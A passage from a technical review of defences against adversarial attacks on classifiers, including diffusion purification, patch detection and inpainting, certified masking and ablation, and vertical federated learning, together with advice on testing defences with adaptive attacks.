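| After averaging 25 neighbouring pixels | 0.19 | 15 |
| Whole perturbation, if its exact shape is known | 10 | 26 |

Denoisers rely heavily on averaging similar neighbouring pixels. Averaging 25 pixels cuts the noise to a fifth of its strength and the irregular dense attack to about a fifth, because positive and negative changes mostly cancel. The patch keeps its full strength because all its pixels changed the same way. The denoiser treats it as part of the scene, much as it would a real white sticker.

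Hiding the patch as thoroughly as the dense attack is hidden would take 16 times as much noise, equivalent to a t* of about 0.58. Lee and Kim found that accuracy falls at a far lower t* than this. Noise that hides a bright square also hides the object in the photograph. Nie and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that DiffPure can't defend against changes to an image's colours.

The last row of the table shows that dense attacks are also a concern. Someone who knew the exact clean image and the exact perturbation could add up the evidence from all 3,072 values and almost always detect the attack through the noise. The noise makes the attack hard to recognise but doesn't destroy it, so an attacker may be able to design a perturbation that survives purification.

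Better training wouldn't fix the problem with large corruptions. Suppose the five temperature sensors read (20, 20, 20, 20, 120) and the purifier adds random noise of about 5 degrees to each. A perfect diffusion model of clean readings treats the result as five equal temperatures plus Gaussian noise of the same strength on each sensor. The most likely room temperature is then about 40 degrees, the same wrong answer that manifold projection gave. A diffusion model can repaint a patch that another method has located, but DiffPure has no step for locating the patch.

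### DiffPure's accuracy under better attacks

Nie and colleagues reported 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against adaptive attacks of up to 8/255, about five points above the best comparable adversarially trained classifier. The attack needed gradients through the whole denoising process, but storing every step takes too much memory, so they used the adjoint method, which recomputes the steps by solving a second equation. The resulting gradients can be inaccurate.

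In Lee and Kim's method, the attacker approximates the purifier with fewer, longer denoising steps and computes the gradient directly. The same PGD attack left DiffPure with 74.4% accuracy using adjoint gradients and 46.8% using Lee and Kim's gradients. *DiffAttack* (2023) also attributes the failure of earlier attacks to unstable gradients, memory costs and randomness. *ADBM* (2024) then introduced a stronger attack. The table shows how DiffPure's accuracy under attack has fallen with one large classifier, always with changes of up to 8/255.

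| Evaluation | DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 71.3% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 51.1% |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | 45.8% |
| Dou and colleagues, 2026 | 42.2% |

DiffPure is still much more robust than HGD, whose accuracy fell to 0% under a smaller attack, but it no longer beats adversarial training. Under Lee and Kim's attack, an adversarially trained classifier scored 66.0%, compared with 46.8% for DiffPure with a classifier of the same size. Putting diffusion purification in front of a larger adversarially trained classifier lowered its robust accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%, although Nie and colleagues had found that combining the two helped. Doubling t* lowered the accuracy further, to 53.0%.

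Randomness also appears to help less than it first did. Nie and colleagues found that removing the fresh noise from the denoising steps cut robust accuracy from 70.6% to 39.9%. In Lee and Kim's tests, the gap was smaller. At t* = 0.1, robust accuracy was 44.8% with a random sampler and 37.2% with one that adds no fresh noise, and at 0.2 the two were about equal. The randomness had probably hindered the attack's gradient calculation more than it removed the perturbation.

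Later tests have also lowered the reported robustness of other diffusion purifiers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, left out the forward noise and steered the denoising towards images that the classifier labels with high confidence. They reported 73.1% on CIFAR-10 using adjoint gradients, but Dou and colleagues later measured 41.7%. Steering by confidence seems especially risky with a patch, because an effective patch makes the classifier confident in the wrong label, and the steering could then move the image further from the correct label.

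### What "unseen attacks" means

Papers on diffusion purification often claim protection against unseen attacks. In one sense every attack is unseen, because the diffusion model never trains on attacks. Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on three kinds of attack, using the same t* for each, and compared it with a classifier adversarially trained on one of them.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | DiffPure |
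|---|---|---|
| Each value changes by at most 8/255 | 49.0% | 70.0% |
| Total length (ℓ2) at most 1 | 19.2% | 70.9% |
| StAdv, small shifts of pixels | 4.8% | 55.0% |

The adversarially trained classifier was much less accurate on kinds of attack it hadn't trained on, while DiffPure's accuracy varied less. The DiffPure figures are probably too high, because they come from attacks using the same kind of gradients that Lee and Kim found unreliable. Still, a purifier trained on noise seems less tied to one measure of perturbation size than a classifier trained on one attack. FlowPure showed the same contrast when the attacker ignored the purifier.

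Dou and colleagues provide a newer comparison using an ℓ1 attack, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. DiffPure scored 44.3% on CIFAR-10, 46.1% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and 13.5% on CIFAR-100. The unfamiliar norm doesn't seem to explain the low CIFAR-100 score, since DiffPure did even worse on that dataset under the usual per-pixel attack, at 11.6%, and its clean accuracy was already poor, at 45.2%. The CIFAR-100 figures are also a little uncertain, because the paper reports DiffPure's accuracy under an ℓ2 attack as 31.5% in one place and 27.5% in another.

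The ℓ1 limit in that test was 12, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, this allows a change of about 1/255 per value. The same budget could instead turn four black pixels white, so the attack can be sparse but does not have to be. The budget is far too small for a sticker, since even a 5 × 5 patch that changes every value by half the range has an ℓ1 norm of 37.5.

DiffPure also did well against the gradient-free Square attack. Nie and colleagues measured 85.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.3% for the undefended classifier. But the attack kept every change within 8/255, so the result is evidence about how DiffPure handles the shape of a perturbation, not about how it handles large changes inside a small area.

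The evidence therefore supports the claim about unseen attacks for several kinds of small perturbation, most strongly when the attacker ignores the purifier. When Nie and colleagues computed attacks on the classifier alone, DiffPure kept 89.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as on clean images. None of these results shows that DiffPure can withstand scattered pixels with arbitrary values, a printed patch or a compromised sensor. Researchers have extended diffusion purification to sound recordings and 3D point clouds, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), but changing the type of data doesn't remove the difficulty with large local corruptions.

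### Raising the noise without losing the image

Lee and Kim tried to improve the trade-off by purifying each image eight times, with little noise in the early rounds and more in the later ones. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46.8% to 55.8%, but the method took about 47 seconds per ImageNet photograph on a modern graphics processor.

*NADD*, from 2026, adds much more noise, with a standard deviation several times the full range of pixel values. Most of the image would be lost if the model had to rebuild it from the noisy version alone, so NADD pulls the result back towards the received image during the early denoising steps. The target is a random point a short distance from that image, which keeps the result close without copying the image exactly. The diffusion model works without the pull in the remaining steps.

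NADD, which steers its output towards the received image, reached 59.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD and 44.2% on ImageNet under attacks of up to 4/255, at about one second per photograph. When the steering continued to the end, robust accuracy fell almost to zero because the purifier rebuilt the attacker's perturbation. Lee and Kim had seen a milder version of this in GDMP, an earlier purifier that uses similar steering and scored 24.1% with it and 38.4% without it. The best point to stop NADD's steering also differed between per-pixel and ℓ2 attacks, so the defender still benefits from knowing which kind to expect.

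NADD's noise is strong enough to hide even the 5 × 5 patch in the earlier example, but the pull would probably bring the patch back. The best results came from targets within a distance of about 1 from the received image, and removing that patch means moving the image by more than 4. A defender could allow a larger distance, but *NADD* found that clean accuracy starts to fall beyond 1.

Dou and colleagues' strongest purifier did slightly better on CIFAR-10, with 62.1% accuracy under PGD. It also kept 41.2% accuracy under the ℓ1 attack on CIFAR-100, three times DiffPure's score. The method is designed to change each received pixel by no more than a small fixed amount, which suits attacks of 8/255 but is too little to turn a white sticker back into the red of a stop sign.

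## Finding the corrupted parts and removing or refilling them

DiffPure fails on large patches partly because it has no step for finding them. A purifier can instead use a locator to mark the parts of the input that look corrupt, delete those parts, and then use a fill-in model to predict them from the rest.

The fill-in model never receives the deleted values, so a deleted reading of 9 million does no more harm than a deleted reading of 900. Suppose a system has ten agents and the locator may delete up to three. For any input, the locator can delete one of 175 possible groups or delete nothing, which gives 176 options. If it always deletes every corrupt block, the purifier has at most 176 possible outputs for each clean vector, whatever the attacker sends. The defender could compute all of these outputs on test data and check that the classifier labels each one correctly.

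Unbounded values then matter only to the locator, which has to identify the corrupted blocks rather than estimate numbers. Training is also simpler because only the locator may need examples of attacks. The fill-in model can learn from clean data with random blocks hidden, and networks trained this way generalise well to unseen masks.

This approach is weakest when the locator misses a corrupt block, because the block's values then reach the fill-in model and can spoil the blocks around it. Finding and refilling corrupt blocks in separate steps also doesn't change the limits on recovery. If three of five temperature sensors send the same false reading, a locator that goes by the majority will delete the two correct readings.

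### Training a network to find patches

In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021; not the group behind CoPur) present SAC, a defence for networks that find objects in photographs. SAC uses a U-net to mark the pixels that belong to a patch. They first trained the U-net on 55,000 photographs, each with a 100 × 100 patch designed to fool the object detector. The patches could use any legal pixel values.

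They then attacked the U-net itself. For each photograph, they computed a patch that made the U-net mark the wrong pixels, then trained the U-net to mark the right ones. This needs no human labelling, because the defender knows where each training patch is.

The U-net may still miss part of a patch, so SAC completes the shape. If the patch is a square of side s, SAC compares the U-net's marks with every s × s square in the image. It deletes each square that differs from the marks in at most a fraction γ of its s² pixels. With s = 100 and γ = 0.2, SAC still deletes the whole patch when the marks are wrong at up to 2,000 pixels. When the size is unknown, SAC tries several sizes, starting with a small γ and raising it until a square fits.

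The table gives mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and labelling objects, on 1,000 photographs from the COCO dataset. Each attacked photograph has a 100 × 100 patch.

| Defence | Clean | Oblivious attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

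SAC blacks out the patch instead of filling it in, yet it recovers most of the lost precision. Most of the improvement came from attacking the U-net, which locates the patch, during training. Under the adaptive attack, the U-net scored 18.7 after the first stage of training and 40.5 after the second, in which it was itself attacked. Shape completion added the last 3.5 points. A locator trained only on attacks against the object detector therefore gives very little protection when the attacker targets the locator too.

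SAC also coped with several kinds of patches missing from its training. It scored 39.2 against adaptive patches of 125 × 125 pixels and more than 40 against patches computed by two other methods, and it stayed robust to circular, elliptical and rectangular patches. It did worse when the attacker made the patches fainter than those in training, which had used the full range of pixel values.

The evidence from printed patches is more limited. SAC cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 7.97% to 2.17%, but the test set had only 138 photographs of six patches, so successes fell from 11 to three.

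### Refilling the hole with a diffusion model

Blacking out a corrupted region can hide something the classifier needs. *DIFFender* (Kang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses one diffusion model both to find the patch and to fill that region with new image content.

To find the patch, DIFFender first adds noise to the image at t* = 0.5. It then denoises the image twice, each time in a single step, once with a text prompt such as "adversarial" and once without a prompt. The two results differ most inside the patch, perhaps because a patch is unlike anything in the natural images the model learned from. DIFFender averages the difference over three repeats, marks the pixels where it is large and slightly enlarges the marked region. Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, then repaints that region from its surroundings.

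The diffusion model needs no training on attacks. Kang and colleagues tuned only the prompts, using eight images attacked with AdvP, so the other three attacks in the table were new to the defence. AdvP and LaVAN both place a computed patch at a random position, and both were adaptive in this test. GDPA also optimises the patch's position, and RHDE searches for the best place to put a realistic sticker. The classifier was Inception-v3, tested on 512 ImageNet photographs that it labels correctly without an attack.

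| Defence | Clean | AdvP | LaVAN | GDPA | RHDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.0% | 8.2% | 64.8% | 39.8% |
| DiffPure | 65.2% | 10.5% | 15.2% | 67.6% | 44.9% |
| Jedi | 92.2% | 67.6% | 20.3% | 74.6% | 47.7% |
| SAC | 92.8% | 84.2% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 41.0% |
| DIFFender, no refilling | 86.3% | 84.0% | 66.8% | 69.5% | 48.0% |
| DIFFender | 91.4% | 88.3% | 71.9% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

DiffPure's scores confirm that adding noise to the whole image does little against a patch. Most of DIFFender's protection comes from finding and deleting the patch, and refilling adds about four to six points. Such defences can generalise badly. Jedi, which looks for regions of unusually high entropy and uses an autoencoder to complete the mask over them, scored 67.6% against AdvP but only 20.3% against LaVAN.

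Realistic stickers are the hardest case for DIFFender. It raised accuracy by less than 14 points under RHDE, which uses such stickers, compared with 88 points under AdvP. A locator that searches for unnatural regions will have trouble finding a sticker that looks natural. DIFFender did much better on printed stickers with meaningless patterns. In frames of ten everyday objects, it raised accuracy from 28.9% to 80.9% when the camera faced the object, and kept it above 73% at other angles and distances.

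*MSID* (Popovici, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft, chooses which regions to repaint by dividing the image into small regions at several scales, covering each in turn and measuring how much the classifier's output changes. It then repaints the most influential regions with a pretrained diffusion model. It beat earlier purifiers by up to 5.42 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.75 on ImageNet under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

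However, Popovici tested MSID on attacks that can change the whole image, such as small dense noise and colour changes, and not on patches. Under a dense attack, the surroundings that guide the repainting are corrupt too, so the results are little evidence of how MSID would handle a patch. On clean images, the method also risks painting over the object itself, which may be the most influential region.

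### Letting agents check one another

A corrupted patch in a photograph can be compared with the patches around it, but features from a phone's microphone have no neighbouring patches. *VFLIP* instead checks whether each participant's block of features is consistent with the other participants' blocks. It uses a masked autoencoder trained on the blocks that participants sent in the last round of training. The autoencoder learns to predict a hidden block from all the others, and also to predict one block from a single other block.

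VFLIP handles each new input as follows:

1. Predict every block from each of the other blocks separately. With ten agents, this gives 90 predictions.
2. Compare each prediction with the block that actually arrived. If the gap is more than about two standard deviations above its average in training, count one vote against the block.
3. Delete any block with votes from more than half the number of participants.
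4. Feed the remaining blocks to the autoencoder, which reconstructs the full set for the classifier.

This voting rule works well for values of any size, even without training on them. If an attacker sends a block of enormous values, the honest participants' predictions of it don't change, so the block is far enough from those predictions that they all vote against it. The block also produces absurd predictions of everyone else's blocks, but these add only one vote against each block. As long as fewer than half of the participants are malicious, they can't delete an honest block without votes from honest participants. If a malicious block survives, it must be within the threshold of at least one honest participant's prediction. The argument assumes that the attackers didn't distort the predictions or thresholds during training.

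The rule is less reassuring against subtle attacks. With four participants, a block is rejected only if all three others vote against it. With eight participants, three of them attackers, rejection takes five votes, so every honest participant must object if the attackers protect one another. A single honest participant whose data are a poor predictor of the attacker's could let the block through. That would be a problem for a phone and a watch, where the time of day predicts accelerometer readings poorly.

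VFLIP was tested against backdoor attacks and cut their average success rate across five datasets from 84.4% to 7.57%. With three attackers among eight participants, the success rate of one attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 5.68%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.4%. Attacks still succeeded about 17% of the time on a bank-marketing dataset.

These results include a test of unseen patterns, although the paper doesn't present it as one. The two training exercises hide either one block or all but one, so neither covers the case where VFLIP deletes three of eight blocks and the autoencoder has to work from the other five. The attackers had used the same triggers in the training data, so the false values were new only in appearing alongside honest blocks from the wrong class. VFLIP also did better than other defences over a 45-fold range of trigger sizes.

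In the adaptive test, the attackers added triggers to examples of other classes in the last round of training, so that the autoencoder would learn to accept the triggers. This slightly raised the success rate against VFLIP but weakened the backdoor. An attacker could instead search for the most harmful block that stays under the voting thresholds, which would probably be more dangerous.

RIP applies the same idea to attacks that begin only after training. Cho and colleagues train the masked autoencoder in advance, without examples of attacks, then test it against feature flipping and LR-BA, the subtle attack that often defeated CoPur. With one attacker among four participants, RIP increased robust accuracy by an average factor of 18. For the average to be that high, accuracy without a defence must have been below 6% in at least one test, so the factor doesn't measure how close RIP came to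 clean accuracy. The paper describes no adaptive attack.

### Masking every possible patch

*PatchCleanser* avoids having to recognise a patch. Its standard setting uses 36 overlapping masks, at least one of which hides the whole patch. The defence works in two rounds:

1. Apply each mask separately and classify the 36 masked images. If the labels all agree, output that label.
2. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority label, leave it in place and add each of the 36 masks as a second one. If all of these images get the same label, output it.
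3. If no minority label passes this test, output the majority label.

Suppose a patch on a photograph of a dog makes the classifier answer "cat". The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean photograph correctly under every pair of masks. At least one first mask hides the patch and gives "dog", so the labels can't all be "cat". If "cat" is a minority label, each mask that produced it left some of the patch visible. A second mask that hides the patch then gives "dog", so "cat" fails the test. If "dog" is a minority label, the first mask that hides the patch passes, because every second mask also gives "dog". The defence therefore always outputs "dog", whatever the patch contains and however much the attacker knows.

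Checking one photograph takes 36 predictions with single masks and 630 with pairs, or 666 in total. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass, and no permitted attack can push accuracy on the test set below it. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet with a vision transformer, whose accuracy without a defence or an attack is 84.8%. The last two rows come from a sample of 500 images.

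| Patch on a 224 × 224 image | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Square, 1% of the pixels | 66.4% |
| Square, 2% | 62.1% |
| Square, 3% | 59.0% |
| Square, 64 × 64 (8%) | 46.1% |
| Square, 112 × 112 (25%) | 20.5% |
| Any rectangle up to 1% | 49.8% |
| Two squares, 1% each | 45.8% |

The best earlier method certified 26.0% of images at the 2% patch size. PatchCleanser also kept 83.9% accuracy on clean images, so the defence loses little accuracy when there is no attack. Defending against two patches is harder because each mask becomes a pair of masks, and certification requires checking every set of four.

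The certificate depends heavily on how well the classifier tolerates masks. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, the original PatchCleanser certified 1.7% of traffic-sign images with one network and 4.8% with another. Training the same networks on masked signs raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, and reduced clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Before this training, the defence had 72.8% accuracy against real patches, slightly below the 76.1% of one undefended network.

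### Faster masks and certificates for inputs that arrive already patched

PatchCleanser took about 0.67 seconds per photograph in tests with 36 masks. A faster setting with fewer, larger masks took 0.08 seconds but certified only 44.3% of images. *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply the masks to features inside the network instead of to the image, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to photographs with several labels.

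*CertMask* removes the second round of masking, so the number of predictions grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. Its masks overlap so that at least k of them hide any patch. If the labels disagree and one of them appears exactly k times, CertMask outputs that label, on the reasoning that it came from the k masks that hid the patch. *CertMask* reports certified accuracy up to 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's.

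This rule seems to leave a gap. If an attacker designs a patch that changes the label on exactly k of the masked images where it is still visible, and leaves the rest correct, the wrong label appears k times and CertMask outputs it. PatchCleanser's second round would reject that label. A defender should check how CertMask's certificate excludes this attack before relying on the higher figures.

PatchCleanser's certification check needs a clean image, but a deployed system receives images that may already have a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that the usual check always fails on a successfully attacked version of a certified image. The mask that hides the patch restores the original label, which disagrees with the label of the unmasked image. PatchCleanser may still output the right label, but the user gets no proof that it is right.

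MRCert first uses pairs of masks to test for a patch. If it detects one, it looks for a mask that gives a label that stays the same when any two more masks are added. It issues a certificate if adding a third doesn't change the label either. This works because an input that already has one patch contains at most two if an attacker adds another. MRCert reached 35.1% certified accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs with a patch 16 pixels wide, where PatchCURE certified none. It needs more computation, because 36 masks give 66,711 combinations of one to four masks.

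### Masking agents instead of pixels

PatchCleanser's proof doesn't depend on the patch being square, so it also works for agents. If one agent out of ten may be corrupt, the defender needs ten masks, each hiding one agent. The predicted label must be right with any one or two agents hidden, which takes 55 predictions to check. If three may be corrupt, the defender needs 120 masks, each hiding three agents. The label must then be right with any three to six agents hidden, which takes 792 predictions to check.

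In general, the certificate requires the label to survive the loss of any 2q blocks, which is also the condition for recovery to be possible at all. Double masking therefore uses all the available redundancy, provided the classifier handles missing blocks well. But the number of masks grows with the number of corruption patterns. Ten corrupt agents out of a hundred would require about 1.7 × 10¹³ masks.

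### Voting over random subsets

Randomised ablation, one of the methods Liu and colleagues compared with CoPur, scales better. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) keep k of the d features, chosen at random, hide the rest and classify what remains. They repeat this many times and output the most common label. They give hidden pixels a special code so that the network can distinguish a missing pixel from a black one.

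If the attacker changes ρ features, any subset that avoids them all gives the same label as before. The attack can therefore change a label's share of the vote by at most the fraction of subsets that include a changed feature:

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k),

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from d. If a label's share p on the received input satisfies p − Δ > 0.5, no permitted attack can change the result. The size of the false values doesn't appear in the formula, because a subset with a corrupt feature can do no worse than vote for the wrong label.

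With ten agents, there are 210 subsets of four, and each agent appears in 84 of them, or 40%. If 190 subsets vote for "sitting" and one agent then turns malicious, at least 106 still vote for "sitting", which is a majority. If only 189 had voted for it, just 105 would be certain to remain, which is exactly half. The certificate therefore requires more than 90% of the original vote.

With two corrupt agents, only 70 subsets avoid both of them, so the attacker can affect 67% of the vote and no certificate is possible. Smaller subsets reduce the affected share, as the table shows. A certificate is possible only where that share is below 50%, and the original majority must exceed 50% plus that share.

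| Corrupt agents out of ten | Subsets of 1 | Subsets of 2 | Subsets of 3 | Subsets of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 2 | 20% | 38% | 53% | 67% |
| 3 | 30% | 53% | 71% | 83% |
| 4 | 40% | 67% | 83% | 93% |

To withstand three corrupt agents out of ten, a simple vote must use subsets of one agent, and at least nine of the ten must give the right label on their own. Few phone sensors could do that. Double masking can also withstand three corrupt agents if the classifier is right with every group of four to seven agents. It needs less redundancy because it checks whether labels stay the same when it removes more agents, whereas a simple vote gives full weight to every subset that contains a corrupt agent.

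The same weakness limits ablation on images. On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi kept 45 of 784 pixels and still classified about 97% of the images correctly, and the median certificate held for up to eight changed pixels. On ImageNet the median was 16 pixels, while a 32 × 32 sticker covers 1,024. The certificates are conservative, though, since actual attacks on the digits had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed.

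Ablation becomes more useful when there are many agents. With ten corrupt agents out of a hundred and subsets of four, the attacker can affect about 35% of the vote. A label with more than 85% of the original vote is safe whichever ten agents are corrupt (1.7 × 10¹³ possibilities) and however large their false values are. The defender can estimate the vote from a few thousand random subsets, with a small allowance for sampling error. But four agents chosen at random must nearly always be enough to determine the label, and the system outputs only the label and does not repair the missing features.

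## Testing the defence against attacks built for it

Double masking and random voting have proofs of robustness, but most purifiers don't, so the defender has to attack them to find out how well they work. A weak attack can make a poor defence look good, as happened with HGD.

A test for structured corruption has five steps:

1. Attack the whole pipeline, including the purifier.
2. Search for the most damaging group of agents as well as the most damaging values.
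3. Repeat the attack with false values of many sizes, from plausible to absurd.
4. Retrain the purifier with some patterns and sizes left out, then attack it with those.
5. Report accuracy for the worst pattern beside the average, along with clean accuracy, recovery error and the spread between runs.

### Ten agents, up to three of them corrupt

Suppose the defender has a purifier for the phone-and-watch system and 500 clean test inputs. The defender can try all 175 patterns of one to three corrupt agents. For each pattern, the attack changes only the corrupt agents' blocks and uses the gradient of the classifier's error, computed through the classifier, the purifier and any clipping or rejection step. If the purifier uses randomness, the attack averages the gradient over several runs.

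The defender can test attacks of different sizes by measuring how much each feature normally varies in clean data, then limiting the attack to 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 100 and a million times that spread. The defender should also try blocks copied from other clean examples. The tests need to include values between the tiny and the huge, because the most harmful ones may lie just inside the purifier's cutoff.

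This makes 175 × 6 × 500 = 525,000 attacks. Each attack takes 100 steps, so the purifier has to run 52.5 million times. This is feasible for a small network that processes inputs in large batches, but CoPur, at three seconds per input, would take about five years. For a slow defence, the defender can run a short attack on every pattern and then a full attack on the worst few.

Measured accuracy should also not rise when the attacker gains an agent or a higher limit. An attacker who controls agents 1, 2 and 3 can do everything that an attacker with only agents 1 and 2 can do, by leaving agent 3's block unchanged. A limit of five spreads allows every change that a limit of two allows. If accuracy does rise, the attack has missed a more damaging change that was available to it, and the defender should restart it from the best values found under the tighter restriction.

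The test described earlier, which holds out pairs of agents, covers unseen patterns. The purifier should also be tested on unseen sizes of change. One version could train on changes of up to two spreads and be tested on changes of five. Another could train without the middle of the range and be tested there, since AdvFilter did worst at moderate strengths even after training on them. These versions are only for testing, and the deployed purifier should train on all the patterns and sizes.

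### What to report

The "worst pattern" can be the worst single choice of corrupt agent across all inputs or the worst choice for each input. Suppose that each of the ten agents, when corrupt, can fool the system on a different 5% of inputs. Accuracy is 95% if the attacker controls the same agent throughout, but 50% if the attacker can choose a new agent for each input. The 95% figure applies to a dishonest company that always controls the same block, and the 50% figure to someone who can tamper with any of the connections.

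Chance can also make the worst pattern look worse than it is. With 500 inputs and a true accuracy of 80%, one measurement is typically off by about 1.8 points. If all 175 patterns were equally harmful and their errors were independent, the lowest measured accuracy would be nearly five points too low on average. The defender should therefore find the worst pattern on one set of inputs and measure it again on another. Training several purifiers from different random starting weights shows how much the result depends on those weights.

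Recovery error, the distance between the purifier's output and the clean features, is most useful when the defender measures it separately for honest and corrupt blocks. A large error in the honest blocks means the false values have spread.

It also helps to run the same test with the corrupt agents sending nothing. If accuracy is just as low, the main problem is probably that the remaining blocks hold too little information or that the purifier fills gaps badly. If accuracy is much higher, the purifier is letting false values through.

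### Searching for the most damaging agents

If ten of a hundred agents are corrupt, the defender can't test every possible group of ten, and a random sample of groups gives a better estimate of the average damage than of the worst. *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats the search for the most damaging group as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces many slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of plays between trying new machines and returning to the best one so far.

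Here each machine is a group of agents, and its payout is the share of a batch of inputs on which the attack succeeds using that group. The search estimates each group's success rate and tries groups more often when their estimates are high or uncertain. To save time, it drops groups whose best result is below the highest average of any group so far.

On six datasets, the attack forced a chosen label 38% to 99% of the time. The best group of agents did much better than the others, and choosing a random group each round succeeded steadily but less often. In one test, seven agents each held a strip of a clothing photograph. After about 140 rounds, the search settled on one of the 21 possible pairs, agents 1 and 7. These presumably held the outer edges of the picture, which a tester might not have checked.

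The attack by Yao and colleagues used only the probabilities that the server returned, with up to 2,000 queries per input, so it automatically accounted for any purifier in the pipeline. Projection through an autoencoder, the best of the three defences they tried, cut the success of untargeted attacks by 35% to 72% when changes were limited to 10% of the feature range. Without a defence, raising the limit beyond 30% of the range barely helped the attacker.

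The largest search on a real system covered all 3,276 possible groups of three agents out of 28. Yao and colleagues recommend starting with an average of two to five trials per group. For groups of three out of a hundred agents, that means at least 323,400 trials, and testing every group of ten out of a hundred is impossible.

A defender could narrow the search by building a group one agent at a time, each time choosing the agent that adds the most harm. Reaching ten agents this way takes 955 trials, and swapping members in and out may make the group more harmful. This search can miss agents that do harm only together, like three of the five temperature sensors, so the defender should also start from many random groups. Even then, the search may miss a more harmful group.

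### Attacks that stay plausible

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *VTarbel* why testing a detector against older attacks can make it look better than it is. They studied detectors that reject unusual combinations of features. One earlier attack had a 0% success rate in all eight tests against an autoencoder-based detector because the attack's false features were too extreme.

In one attack built for this defence, the attacker behaves honestly at first and collects the labels the system returns. The attacker uses them to build rough copies of the classifier and the detector, then looks for features that produce the target label without triggering the copied detector. On CIFAR-10, this succeeded about 90% of the time with two different classifiers. It worked about as well when the attacker copied the wrong type of detector.

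A stricter detector helped less when the attacker adjusted to it. Tan and colleagues lowered the detector's threshold until 70% of clean training examples would have exceeded it. The attack still succeeded 29% of the time when the attacker made no adjustment, and 62% of the time when the attacker applied an equally strict limit to the copied detector.

Most of these tests had only two parties. The attack weakened as the number of parties rose to ten and the attacker's share of the features shrank. The results are therefore more worrying for a bank with one data provider than for a phone-and-watch system with ten agents. The bank could instead use the audit by Huang and colleagues, which distinguished tampered answers from honest ones without error in their tests.

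### How to read a failed attack

An attack can fail because the defence is good or because the attack is bad. A useful check is to give the attacker control of all ten agents and no limit on the values it sends. Accuracy should fall to almost zero, because the attacker can send a complete set of features from another example. If accuracy doesn't fall that far, the attack isn't working properly.

Defences against large corruptions can also stop an attack by accident. Once a locator deletes a block or a clipping step caps a value, small changes to that block or value usually have no effect on the output. The gradient is then zero, so an attack that started from an extreme value makes no progress. The defender should also run attacks that start from clean values and from copied blocks, and try a search that needs only the system's outputs.

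Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, give several examples of failed attacks that made a defence look stronger than it was. They tested purifiers that compress and decompress each image, which may discard the attack along with other fine detail. When they attacked one of these, Hyperprior, using its own gradient, it kept 78.8% accuracy, about the same as on clean images. Replacing that gradient with random noise made almost no difference, so the gradient had contained no useful information. They then trained a second network to imitate Hyperprior and used that network's gradient instead, which cut accuracy to 1.0%.

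The table compares weaker and stronger tests of four purifiers on ImageNet images. The DiffPure figures come from Wang and colleagues.

| Purifier and limit | Weaker test | Accuracy | Stronger test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior, 4/255 | its own gradient | 78.8% | gradient of an imitation | 1.0% |
| JPEG compression repeated 50 times, 8/255 | gradient through 50 rounds | 67.9% | gradient through one round | 7.1% |
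| CRDR, realistic setting, 4/255 | 10 steps | 36.1% | 400 steps | 19.2% |
| DiffPure, 4/255 | attack on the classifier alone | 94.0% | attack through a similar purifier | 36.4% |

The JPEG result overturned a claim that Räber and colleagues had made themselves in an earlier paper, that repeated compression strengthens the defence.

### Why realistic reconstructions are hard to attack

CRDR, another compression model, has a setting that controls how realistic its output looks. At the realistic setting, it fills in lost detail with plausible inventions, such as new leaf texture. Under the strongest of several adaptive attacks with changes of up to 4/255, accuracy was 34.5% at the realistic setting and 16.3% at the less realistic one. Part of this gap comes from the difference in clean accuracy, which was 61.7% and 46.0% respectively, but the realistic setting also kept a larger share of its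 clean accuracy under attack.

Räber and colleagues suggest that realistic images stay close to those the classifier trained on, and that the invented detail hides what remains of the attack. They argue that realism doesn't work by making gradients useless, because the classifier's error varied about as irregularly at both realism settings. This is reasonable evidence that realism doesn't make gradients less useful than CRDR already does. But the error was about six times as irregular with CRDR as without it, and longer attacks cut accuracy sharply at both settings, so some of CRDR's apparent robustness came from attacks that stopped too early.

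They also ran a small test on Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier. An imitation network gave no useful gradient, so they computed the gradient through the whole of a weakened purifier with nine denoising steps. They began with 64 images that the system classified correctly and allowed changes of up to 8/255. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the second half of a 100-step attack, and only nine of the 64 images (14.1%) were classified correctly at every step.

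The 14.1% is a somewhat harsh worst-case figure. The purifier is random, so it sometimes causes a mistake even on a clean image, and at least one mistake is more likely over a hundred tries. The figure is fair for an attacker who can keep retrying, while 28.1% is closer to the result of a single attempt. The test took two days on two powerful graphics processors, which helps explain why large tests of diffusion purifiers are rare.

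### Why substitute gradients can fail

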